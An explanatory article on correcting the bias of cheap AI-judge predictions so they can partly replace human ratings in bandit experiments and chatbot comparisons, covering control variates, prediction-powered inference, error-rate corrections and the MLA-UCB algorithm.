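# Using cheap, biased AI predictions in place of costly human evaluation in sequential experiments, and correcting their bias

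## How a biased prediction can reduce the need for human evaluation

A sequential experiment tries several options a few trials at a time and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The idea began with clinical trials, where doctors want to stop giving patients a treatment that is doing badly, and websites now use it to choose advertisements and page designs. The result of a trial is often a human judgement or behaviour, such as how a person rates a chatbot's reply or whether they act on a message. These human evaluations are slow and expensive to collect, but a machine-learning model can predict them for a tiny fraction of the price. Where people would be judging a text, the predictor is often an AI judge, a language model that grades the text instead.

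These predictions, which statisticians call surrogates, tend to err in consistent directions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults of AI judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order, and notes that most evaluation pipelines still treat the verdicts as truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. Ignoring the predictions avoids their bias but means paying full price for human ratings. An old statistical correction works better than either trusting the predictions or ignoring them. Using a modest set of items scored by both people and the model, it lets even a badly biased predictor replace some of the human ratings, provided its scores rise and fall with the human ones.

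Suppose a company has four versions of a customer-service chatbot, A to D. For each customer question, one version writes a reply, and a person marks it acceptable (1) or not (0). In the long run, people would accept 60% of A's replies, 55% of B's, 50% of C's and 40% of D's. The company doesn't know these rates and has to pay for human ratings to estimate them.

### Choosing while still learning

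This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play next. Each chatbot version is an arm, and each rated reply is a pull. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that the player has to balance exploiting arms that have done well against exploring arms that might do better. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm on every pull. If the company gives each version 100 questions, it can expect to lose 5 acceptable replies by using B instead of A, 10 by using C and 20 by using D, for a total regret of 35.

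Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms keep regret low by adding a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average so far and pulling the arm with the highest total. In the textbook version that Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, the margin is σ√(2 ln t / n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating, t is the current round and n is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm. Suppose that by round 200 version A averages 0.60 over 100 ratings and version B averages 0.50 over 20. With σ = 0.5 the margins are about 0.16 and 0.36, so B's total of 0.86 beats A's 0.76 and the algorithm gives B the next question. B has the lower average, but with only 20 ratings it could easily be the better version. As B gets more ratings its margin shrinks, and the algorithm goes back to A unless B's average has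 risen.

The company may not mind a few poor replies during the test and may only want to know which version to launch. The task is then best-arm identification, which *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) traces to work of the 1950s on "ranking and identification problems". *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence in Restless Bandits* (2023) describes two forms of the task. In the fixed-confidence form, the experimenter states how sure the answer must be and tries to reach it with as few pulls as possible. In the fixed-budget form, the number of pulls is given and the experimenter tries to minimize the probability of error. Getting a reliable answer conflicts with keeping regret low. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recalls a known result that very small regret implies a large probability of naming the wrong arm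 at the end. This is because an algorithm with very small regret hardly ever pulls the runner-up, so it learns little about it.

When A and B are close in quality, telling them apart takes many human ratings. To estimate the difference between them to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 770 human ratings of each.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the company has an AI judge grade the replies instead. Compared with human scores, the judge's scores will be too high on some replies and too low on others, and they may also be too high or too low on average. This average gap between prediction and human evaluation is the prediction bias. If single predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.005. A bias of 0.10 doesn't shrink as predictions are added,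 so after 10,000 of them the confidence interval around the judge's average is very narrow but centered about 0.10 away from the true average human score.

The judge's bias can change which version wins only if it differs between arms. If the judge overrates every version by 0.10, its averages settle at 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, and A still wins. But suppose the judge overrates long replies and version B writes long ones, so that it overrates A by 0.02 and B by 0.12. Its averages then settle at 0.62 and 0.67, which wrongly puts B ahead, and more predictions will only make the company more certain of the mistake. In general, the order of two arms flips when the bias in favour of the worse one exceeds the bias in favour of the better one by more than the true gap between them. The closest comparisons are therefore the easiest to get wrong, and they are also the ones for which the company would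 most like to save on ratings.

Ji and colleagues think it is unrealistic in most applications to assume that predictions rank the arms correctly, because experiments usually test something new and the model has to extrapolate. If the biases can differ between arms without limit, predictions alone cannot identify the best arm, no matter how many predictions are collected.

Biased predictions can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of whether 600 people would choose green energy when it was the default and when they had to opt in. A language model predicted each person's choice under both conditions from a long personal profile. In the human data, making green energy the default raised the share choosing it by 0.25. When the researchers used the model's prediction for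 the condition each person had not faced, the estimated effect was −0.20, so an experimenter relying on that figure would have picked the wrong framing with some confidence.

The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers are starting to use AI predictions as stand-ins for clinical outcomes. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that traditional stand-ins have a "notorious history of failures". A model can predict individual patients' outcomes accurately and still get the difference between two treatments wrong.

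### The corrected mean

The correction works on one arm at a time, so take version A. People rate n of its replies, and the judge scores the same n replies. The judge also scores N further replies by version A that no person has rated, the offline pool. Write H̄ for the average human score on the n replies, P̄ for the judge's average on those same replies, and Q̄ for the judge's average on the pool. The corrected mean is

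H̄ − λ(P̄ − Q̄),

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the predictions get.

The term in brackets is the difference between the judge's average scores on two sets of replies. Suppose people accept 58 of 100 replies, so that H̄ = 0.58, while the judge averages 0.74 on those 100 and 0.70 on a pool of 900. The judge may be far too lenient, so the 0.74 is weak evidence of quality. But the gap of 0.04 means that, by the judge's standards, the 100 replies people happened to see were slightly better than version A's usual work, so the human average is probably a little too high. With λ = 0.63 (explained shortly), the estimate moves down by 0.025, to about 0.555.

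The correction adds no bias. If the rated replies and the pool come from the same population, P̄ and Q̄ have the same expected value, however biased the judge is, so λ times their difference is zero on average. For any λ fixed in advance, the corrected mean therefore has the same expected value as H̄, which is the true human average. At λ = 0, the corrected mean is H̄ itself. At λ = 1, it is Q̄ + (H̄ − P̄), the judge's average on the pool plus the average residual, where a residual is the human score minus the prediction for the same reply. This version is perhaps the easiest to picture, because it shifts the judge's scores on the pool to correct for its average error on the replies people have rated.

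What remains is to choose λ so that the estimate varies as little as possible. Let σ² be the variance of a human score, τ² the variance of a prediction, and ρ their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together across replies. H̄ has variance σ²/n. The pool is independent of the rated replies, so P̄ − Q̄ has variance τ²(1/n + 1/N). H̄ and P̄ come from the same replies and have covariance ρστ/n. Putting these together, the variance of the corrected mean is

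σ²/n − 2λρστ/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N).

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = ρ(σ/τ) × N/(n + N).

The first factor, ρσ/τ, is the slope of the line that best predicts human scores from the judge's scores. The second reduces the weight when the pool is small, because Q̄ is then itself uncertain. Substituting this λ back in gives the variance

(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

Ji and colleagues' result for the normal distribution gives another way to read the formula, by splitting the error into two independent parts. The first part comes from the share of the variance in human scores that the predictions can explain, ρ², and is averaged over all n + N replies. The second comes from the remaining share, 1 − ρ², and is averaged only over the n replies that people rated. Increasing N therefore shrinks the first part toward zero but doesn't change the second.

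### What the correlation is worth

With n = 100, σ = 0.5 and no predictions, the standard error of version A's average is 0.050. If the correlation is 0.7 and the pool contains 900 replies, then ρ² is 0.49, N/(n + N) is 0.9, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.441 = 0.559 of its original value. The standard error is then about 0.037, which would take about 179 ratings to reach without predictions. (If predictions and human scores have the same variance, the best λ is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, the value used above.) An unlimited pool would lower the standard error only to about 0.036, equivalent to 196 ratings, so the first 900 predictions provide most of the gain.

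Adding 0.15 to every prediction raises P̄ from 0.74 to 0.89 and Q̄ from 0.70 to 0.85, so their difference is still 0.04. The variances and the correlation don't change either, so λ stays at 0.63 and the estimate at 0.555. Doubling every prediction also leaves the estimate unchanged, because P̄ − Q̄ doubles and the best λ halves. The judge can therefore use a different scale from the raters, and score far too generously on it, without biasing the estimate. Because each arm gets its own correction, the judge can also favour version B without biasing the comparison.

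A prediction can reduce the need for human evaluation even when it doesn't distinguish between the versions. Suppose a model predicts from the customer's question alone whether any chatbot is likely to answer it acceptably. It gives every version the same score on a given question, so it cannot rank them. But hard questions lower both its scores and the human ratings, so the two are correlated.

The correlation is usually too low for large savings. The table repeats the calculation for 100 human ratings at four correlations.

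| Correlation ρ | Worth in human ratings, pool of 900 | Worth in human ratings, unlimited pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 102 | 102 |
| 0.37 | 114 | 116 |
| 0.70 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 369 | 526 |

The first two rows use correlations that Arbour and colleagues measured between people's choices and a language model's predictions of them, about 0.13 in an experiment on organ donation and 0.37 in the one on green energy. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a predictor that looks fairly good can save few ratings. In the contest between A and B, with a large pool, a correlation of 0.7 would cut the 770 ratings per version to about 390, but the company would still need about 660 at 0.37.

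*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) calls ρ² the human annotation saving ratio. It is the fraction of human ratings an evaluator can skip without losing precision when the judge's true average is known. A company can estimate this ratio from a small batch of human ratings before committing to a budget.

In a bandit, a large pool and a correlation of 0.7 shrink the margin of uncertainty around each arm to about √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, of its original size. B's margin in the earlier example would fall from 0.36 to roughly 0.26. The smaller margin lets the algorithm stop testing a poor version sooner.

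The correction helps less at the start of an experiment, when each arm has only a handful of ratings. Nobody knows the best λ beforehand, so experimenters estimate it from the same replies, which adds variance. *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Szechtman, 2003) gives the increase for normally distributed data when the average of the predictions is known exactly. With one predictor, estimating λ multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3), an increase of about 1% at 100 ratings and 14% at 10. At 10 ratings, the correction reduces variance overall only if the correlation between predictions and human ratings exceeds about 0.35. When the data aren't normally distributed, estimating λ from the same replies also introduces a slight bias, which Zhou and colleagues describe as usually negligible. With many arms and few ratings for each, it may make more sense to pool information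 across arms, for example with a two-task Gaussian process, which models the human and predicted scores as two correlated unknown functions of the same input.

### Where the method comes from

The formula is much older than AI judges and is known in computer simulation as the method of control variates. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and whose average is already known. One of Szechtman's examples is using simulation to price a stock option when the stock's volatility keeps changing. The analyst runs a second simulation with the same random numbers but constant volatility, for which a formula gives the exact price. If the second simulation's price is too high, the first's probably is too, so the analyst adjusts it downwards. Szechtman credits Lavenberg and Welch (1981) with the first complete and rigorous account of the method. With an AI judge,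 the average is not known exactly, so it is estimated from the offline pool.

Biostatisticians arrived at the same idea through clinical trials, where the outcome that matters may be invasive or expensive to measure. One early surrogate for heart muscle damage was the peak level of a cardiac enzyme in the blood. Pepe (1992), in *Inference Using Surrogate Outcome Data and a Validation Sample*, gave an early method for combining a surrogate with a smaller sample in which the true outcome is also known. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect that literature with AI. They point out that a prediction often costs orders of magnitude less than a medical surrogate and is never missing, because the model can always compute it.

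Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method's current name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They wanted confidence intervals that are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, and they extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For averages, their method is the corrected mean with λ = 1, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator.

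Fixing λ at 1 can make the estimate less precise. If predictions and human scores have equal variances and the pool is very large, the variance at λ = 1 is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the plain human average, so the correction reduces the variance only if the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore estimate the best λ from the data. They tested this on 1,596 observations of deforestation in the Amazon, with predictions from satellite images. When most of the observations had labels and the pool was small, the plain average beat the version with λ = 1, and the fitted version beat both. Arbour and colleagues found the same pattern in data on human choices. Setting λ = 1 raised the variance by 36% in the organ-donation experiment and by 8% in the green-energy one, while a fitted coefficient lowered it by about 2% and 14%. When the predictions are useless,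 the fitted λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the human average and very little precision is lost.

### What has to hold

The correction tolerates almost any fault in the predictor. It is much less forgiving about how the data came in.

People and the model have to score the same replies, because the correlation and the bias can only be measured from paired scores. Ji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier bandit method that had biased data only from before the experiment. That method had to assume a known upper bound on the bias, and a cautious bound eliminated the gain from using the biased data.

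The rated replies and the pool also have to come from the same population. Suppose the company built its pool last month, when customers asked easier questions, and the judge's average on it is 0.10 higher for that reason alone. The corrected mean is then too high by λ × 0.10, or 0.063 in the example, which is more than the true gap between A and B. The corrected mean can also be biased if people rate mainly the replies that customers complained about, because the average residual then reflects those replies rather than all of them. Choosing replies at random avoids this. Unequal chances are acceptable if the experimenter knows them, since dividing each residual by its reply's chance of being rated (inverse-propensity weighting) corrects for them. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that when the chance of having a human label depends on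 what that label would be, every method they tried is biased, including the plain average of the human labels.

They also warn against "double-dipping", training the predictor on the same labels that later correct it. A judge tuned on the hundred rated replies will fit those hundred better than it fits the pool, so the residuals will be too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. The usual fix is to split the ratings into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others.

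The derivation above takes n as given, but in a sequential experiment a bandit algorithm checks the results after every round to decide how often to pull each arm. An interval with a 95% chance of containing the true value at one look has a lower chance of containing it at every one of a thousand looks, so the margins have to be wider than the simple formula gives.

Finally, the human scores have to measure what the company wants to know. The correction removes bias only relative to the average human rating. If the raters cannot check the refund policy, they will accept a confident reply that gets it wrong, and the corrected mean will be a precise estimate of how often raters accept replies, including wrong ones. A better judge or a larger pool would not fix this, and fifty ratings from staff who know the policy might be more useful than either.

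## Comparing two chatbots with fewer human votes

Comparing two chatbots with the number of human votes fixed in advance shows how many votes a real AI judge can save without any adaptive choices. Both chatbots answer the same prompts, and people vote for the better answer in each pair. Chatbot A's win rate is its share of the votes, with a tie counting as half. The public website Chatbot Arena ranks language models from such votes, and even there votes are scarce. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the site's mathematics leaderboard of October 2026, where the votes were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model.

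Zhou and colleagues measured how many votes an AI judge can replace. Their method, Control Variates Evaluation, uses the corrected mean to estimate a win rate. Suppose chatbots A and B have answered the same 1,000 prompts. The judge first gives each pair of answers a synthetic preference, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when A's answer looks better. A language model such as GPT-4 names the better answer. A reward model, a model trained to score single answers as people would, gives the two answers scores r_A and r_B, and the formula 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)) turns these into a preference.

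People then vote on a random subset, say 200 pairs. The experimenter uses these votes to estimate the weight λ, then corrects the human win rate the same way as a single chatbot's average. The only difference is that the judge's average over the pool covers all 1,000 pairs, including the 200 with votes, so λ needs no separate adjustment for the pool's size.

### What the judges saved

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of votes: Chatbot Arena, with about 33,000 votes on 20 models, and MT-Bench, a smaller set of test prompts, with about 3,400 votes on six. For every pair of models with at least 100 votes, they computed the saving ratio ρ², the share of votes that the judge makes unnecessary. The table gives the average ρ² over pairs and the correlation each average implies. These correlations are approximate because the square root of an average ρ² is not the average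 correlation.

| Judge | Saving, Chatbot Arena | Implied ρ | Saving, MT-Bench | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 0.33 | 5.7% | 0.24 |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 0.41 | 10.9% | 0.33 |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 0.29 | 7.5% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 0.50 | 12.6% | 0.35 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 0.35 | 9.6% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 0.35 | 11.9% | 0.34 |

Off-the-shelf evaluators saved at most 12.2% of human votes. ArmoRM-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, matched the far larger GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. To check that the ratio predicts real savings, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of votes at each sample size for each pair of chatbots and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the votes. The error of the corrected win rate fell almost exactly as fast as the ratio predicted. GPT-4's uncorrected verdicts had a large error that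 more verdicts did not reduce.

Fine-tuning Skywork-8B on existing votes about other models tripled its saving on Chatbot Arena, as measured on contests involving a model left out of the training. An evaluator could do the same when a new chatbot arrives, without collecting new votes for the training. Fine-tuning takes computing time, so it makes most sense for someone who expects to test many chatbots.

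Using votes from other comparisons to rescale a judge's scores is a cheaper way to get more from the judge, but it helps only in some cases. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that stretching or shifting the scores gains nothing in large samples, because the correction already allows for the judge's scale. Only a curved adjustment can help, for instance when the scores bunch together at the top of the scale. If the judge only names a winner, it has just two possible scores, so a curved adjustment can't help either. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that if a judge's predictions point the wrong way on some kinds of prompt, ignoring them there lowers the variance, but the evaluator needs human votes to identify those prompts.

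### Why a judge that looks good can save little

Developers usually describe a judge by its agreement rate, the share of items on which it gives the same verdict as a person. When two chatbots are evenly matched and the judge picks each equally often, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. A correlation of 0.35 means agreement of about 67%, and 0.50 means 75%. Agreement of 67% is less useful than it sounds, because a coin flip would agree half the time and the saving in human votes depends on the square of the correlation.

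The agreement rate is even less informative when people strongly prefer one chatbot. Suppose people prefer A on 90% of prompts, and a judge picks A on a random 90% of prompts without looking at the answers. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and has no bias, but its picks are uncorrelated with their votes, so it doesn't reduce the number of human votes needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can be this useless at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

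Pooling many pairs of chatbots similarly makes a judge look more useful than it is for comparing any one pair. A judge that always picks GPT-4 over a small model will agree with most human votes on that pair. To reduce the number of votes needed to compare the two, it must also predict which prompts the weaker chatbot wins.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also derived a limit on how many human labels any correction can save. In their setting, each of a model's answers is either right or wrong, the judge marks it as one or the other, and people check a random sample. No unbiased method then has a lower variance than the tuned correction, unless it also models how the scores depend on the prompt. Methods that don't do this can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of the human labels.

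They then assume that the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. This is meant to describe the testing of a new frontier model, which may well be better than any available judge. Under this assumption ρ² is at most one-half, so even an unlimited supply of judge scores helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

To see why, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 20 of its answers. The most informative such judge flags all 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Whenever a judge misgrades at least as many answers as the model gets wrong, at least half of the answers it flags are right, so its flags are a poor guide to the failures the evaluator is trying to count. In this example, ρ² is 0.375. For a model with score b, the same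 arrangement gives a ρ² of 1 − 1/(2b), which approaches one-half only as the score approaches 100%.

The limit held up well in tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding judge scores never helped as much as doubling the number of human labels, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Accounting for the judge's uncertainty helped somewhat. When the researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the gain was slightly larger than that from doubling the human labels when the model being graded was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but it stayed below that level for the stronger Claude 3.5.

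On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's verdicts was worth nearly doubling the number of human labels for some models, while Zhou and colleagues found a saving of only 11.9%. The results probably differ because Dorner and colleagues pooled each model's contests against all its opponents, so part of the correlation between GPT-4's verdicts and human votes reflected differences in the opponents' strength. An evaluator can get the benefit of that part without GPT-4 by balancing the number of human votes across opponents. The two teams also treated ties differently.

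The limit does not apply when judging is easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The limit also does not apply to closely matched chatbots, because their "score" is a win rate near 50%, and any judge better than chance agrees with people more often than that. The savings in Zhou and colleagues' close contests are therefore small because the judges predict votes only weakly, and a better judge could in principle save more than half of the human votes.

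### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Medicine has an older remedy for an imperfect judge. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test with known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their formula to AI judges. Let p be the share of contests in which the judge picks A. Its sensitivity is how often it picks A when people do, and its specificity is how often it picks B when people do. The corrected win rate is

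(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose A's true win rate is 60%, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.7. The judge picks A in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66% of contests. The formula then gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which is A's true win rate.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from human votes, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any mistake in them. With 200 votes and unlimited judge verdicts, the standard error in this example is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for counting the votes alone and 2.7 for the tuned correction. If the votes are a random sample of the contests, the error-rate method has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of plain vote counting, so it helps only when ρ² exceeds one-half. Zhou and colleagues found a ρ² of 12.2% for GPT-4, which would make the method's variance about seven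 times that of the votes alone.

The same condition gives a rough idea of how many votes newer judges can save. Lee and colleagues measured the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena contests between Alpaca-13B, a model from 2023, and various opponents. None was accurate enough for the error-rate method to beat plain votes at any win rate, though Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Their ρ² was therefore below one-half, so simple verdicts for A or B would have saved less than half of the votes. On AlpacaEval, another set of prompts with human votes, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the kind of task matters as well as the judge.

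Correcting an AI judge's verdicts with too few human votes can make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never gave the full human ranking, while its corrected verdicts gave it in 37% of trials. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts gave it in 86% of trials, but the correction added noise and reduced this to 46%. With 40% of the votes used for correction, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of trials and the raw one in 61%.

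The error-rate method has an advantage when the votes come from a different set of contests. Suppose the 200 votes date from last month, when an older version of A won only 40% of the time. The tuned correction would combine those votes with this month's verdicts and put the new version at about 47%. The error-rate formula would still give 60%, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. They may well have changed if, for instance, the new version writes longer answers and the judge rates longer answers more highly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers, which would help if the evaluator knows which groups matter.

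### How many votes to collect

Many teams check a judge against a convenient set of expert ratings and, if agreement is high enough, rely on the judge alone from then on. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human ratings just when they could correct the result, and gives a way to plan how many to collect. Let n* be the number of votes the evaluator would need without a judge, and N the number of pairs the judge scores, including those that people also vote on. Rearranged, Kim's equation gives the number of votes needed with the judge as

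n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N).

Without an AI judge, estimating a win rate near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 human votes. If the judge scores 4,000 pairs, a saving ratio of 12.2% reduces this to about 340 votes, and a ratio of 24.8% reduces it to about 300. Scoring more pairs can never reduce the number of votes below n*(1 − ρ²). Sargent and colleagues reach a related conclusion about leaderboards that choose contests adaptively. To keep its rankings valid, the site must continue sampling human votes at random for as long as the judge is imperfect.

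The weak point of any such plan is ρ², which the evaluator has to estimate from a pilot. If the true correlation is 0.35, a pilot of 50 votes could easily give an estimate anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.57, which corresponds to savings of 1% to 33%. It is safer to plan for a low value and update it as votes arrive. The pilot votes count toward the total if the evaluator drew them at random from the same contests.

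A ratio measured on one task may also not hold for another. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied 68 survey tasks in which a language model predicted each respondent's answers. For 38% of the tasks, the predictions did not reduce the variance. Giving every task the same number of human answers produced 10–12% more error than the ideal allocation. A method that used the answers collected so far to learn where the model was unreliable cut this excess to 2–6%.

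### When voters disagree

Two people shown the same pair of answers often vote differently. This disagreement limits how many votes any AI judge can save, though it doesn't bias the win rate, which is an average over voters as well as prompts. Suppose that on every prompt 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, and that the majority favours A on half the prompts. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with a random voter 70% of the time. Its correlation with single votes would be 0.4, so it would save only 16% of the votes.

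An evaluator can respond by averaging several votes on each pair. Emmenegger and colleagues do this in a study of how chatbots' answers about the 2024 US election changed with what the chatbots were told about the user. They assume each item has enough annotators to make disagreement negligible. In the 70–30 example, averaging five votes per pair raises the saving ratio from 16% to 49%. But each pair now needs five votes, and for the same total number of votes the corrected win rate is no more precise than before. If the judge is imperfect, it is less precise, because the votes cover fewer prompts. An evaluator who only wants the win rate should usually use each extra vote on a new prompt. Repeated votes make more sense when the evaluator needs a reliable verdict on each item, or when suitable prompts are scarce.

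Voters can also differ in consistent ways. For example, some may always favour brief answers. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers. More votes from the same few people do not remove this source of error. If individual voters' preference for A varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of ten leaves a standard error of about 3 points however many votes each member casts. The AI judge cannot reduce this error either, because its scores are corrected using the same panel's votes. Reducing it requires recruiting more people.

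## Choosing among language models and videos with predicted rewards

Predictions can make a company's final estimate more precise. They can also help the company stop giving customers a poor chatbot, but only if it adjusts the test as results arrive instead of fixing the number of human votes in advance. Ji, Pan and colleagues designed a bandit algorithm for such adaptive tests, machine learning-assisted upper confidence bound (MLA-UCB), which uses the corrected mean in place of each arm's plain average.

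Every pull produces a true reward and a prediction of that reward. In the chatbot example, one version answers a customer's question, a person rates the reply and the AI judge scores it. Each version also has an offline pool. The company can build this pool before the test by having the version answer old questions and the judge score the answers.

MLA-UCB uses a true reward in every round, so a test on 1,000 customers still needs 1,000 human ratings. But fewer of those customers get a bad reply, because narrower margins of error let the algorithm stop using the poor versions sooner.

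### How the algorithm chooses

After n pulls of an arm, the algorithm fits a straight line that predicts the human scores from the judge's scores. Its estimate of the arm's mean human score is the height of the line at the judge's average over all n + N replies, rated and unrated. In the earlier example, people accepted 58% of version A's 100 rated replies, and the judge averaged 0.74 on those and 0.704 on all 1,000. With a slope of 0.7, the estimate is 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.036, or about 0.555. This is the same corrected mean as before, and it is the intercept of the regression when the judge's scores are measured from their overall average.

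For normally distributed scores, the estimate's error has the two parts described earlier. The error in the judge's average has variance ρ²σ²/(n + N). The error in the height of the line, given the predictions, has variance Z(1 − ρ²)σ²/n, where Z is slightly above 1 and grows when the rated replies are unlike the rest. If the judge's scores on five rated replies average 0.3 above its overall average and have a standard deviation of 0.5, Z is about 1.36. With 100 ratings, Z is usually very close to 1.

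The upper confidence bound adds a margin for each error:

corrected mean + q × (s/√(n + N) + e√(Z/n)).

Here s is the measured standard deviation of the human scores, and e is the standard deviation of those scores around the fitted line. The multiplier q comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. At round t, the algorithm chooses q so that a draw from this distribution exceeds it with probability 1/(2t√(ln t)), which makes the bound more conservative as the test goes on. The algorithm pulls every arm four times to get initial estimates, then always pulls the arm with the highest bound.

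Nobody has to know the variances or the correlation beforehand. When the correlation is strong, the human scores lie close to the line, so e is small and the margin is narrower. If the correlation is zero, e is about as large as s and the predictions don't narrow the margin. With few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so the t-distribution gives a larger q. The judge's bias doesn't appear in the formula.

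The algorithm is slightly more conservative than necessary because its formula uses the full variance of the human scores, while the error in the judge's average depends only on the part of that variance that the predictions explain. Ji and colleagues could not find an estimate of the explained part with the statistical properties required for their proof. They note that the effect is negligible when the pool is much larger than the number of pulls.

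This drawback can matter when the pool is modest. The table gives the margin for version B after 20 ratings at round 200, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and Z close to 1, assuming normally distributed ratings. Without predictions, the margin would be about 0.40 at the same tail probability.

| Correlation ρ | Margin, pool of 900 | Margin, pool of 10,000 | Margin, unlimited pool |
|---|---|---|---|
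| 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.37, a pool of 900 predictions makes the margin wider than it would be without predictions. The corrected mean is more precise, but the algorithm adds the two margins instead of combining them as independent errors. Increasing the pool beyond 900 therefore helps more here than it did for a single estimate, where the first 900 provided most of the gain. Predictions are usually cheap enough that needing more of them is a minor problem.

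### How much regret the predictions save

The natural comparison is with the best algorithm that ignores predictions. Cowan, Honda and Katehakis (2015), in *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances*, found a UCB algorithm whose regret grows as slowly as possible when rewards are normal and their variances are unknown. If Δ is the gap between an arm's true mean and the best arm's, the leading term of its regret over T rounds is the sum, over the worse arms, of

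2Δ ln T / ln(1 + Δ²/σ²).

MLA-UCB has the same leading term with σ² replaced by σ²(1 − ρ²), provided the pools grow somewhat faster than ln T. Ji and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems of this kind can have a smaller leading term, however it uses the predictions. The requirement to do reasonably well on all problems excludes trivial algorithms, such as always choosing version A.

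When the gap is small compared with the noise, ln(1 + x) is close to x, and the formula is roughly 2σ²(1 − ρ²) ln T / Δ. Regret is therefore multiplied by about 1 − ρ². For versions B, C and D, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 customers, the leading terms add up to about 164 lost acceptable replies without predictions and 85 with predictions that have a correlation of 0.7. The saving is smaller when the gap is large. For an arm two standard deviations worse than the best one, the same correlation cuts the leading term by only 26%, because a few ratings are enough to reject that arm even without predictions.

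The bound includes only the correlations of the worse arms. To stop choosing B, the algorithm must become confident that B's mean is below A's. This depends mainly on how fast B's margin shrinks, because the algorithm pulls A so often that it soon has a good estimate of A's mean anyway.

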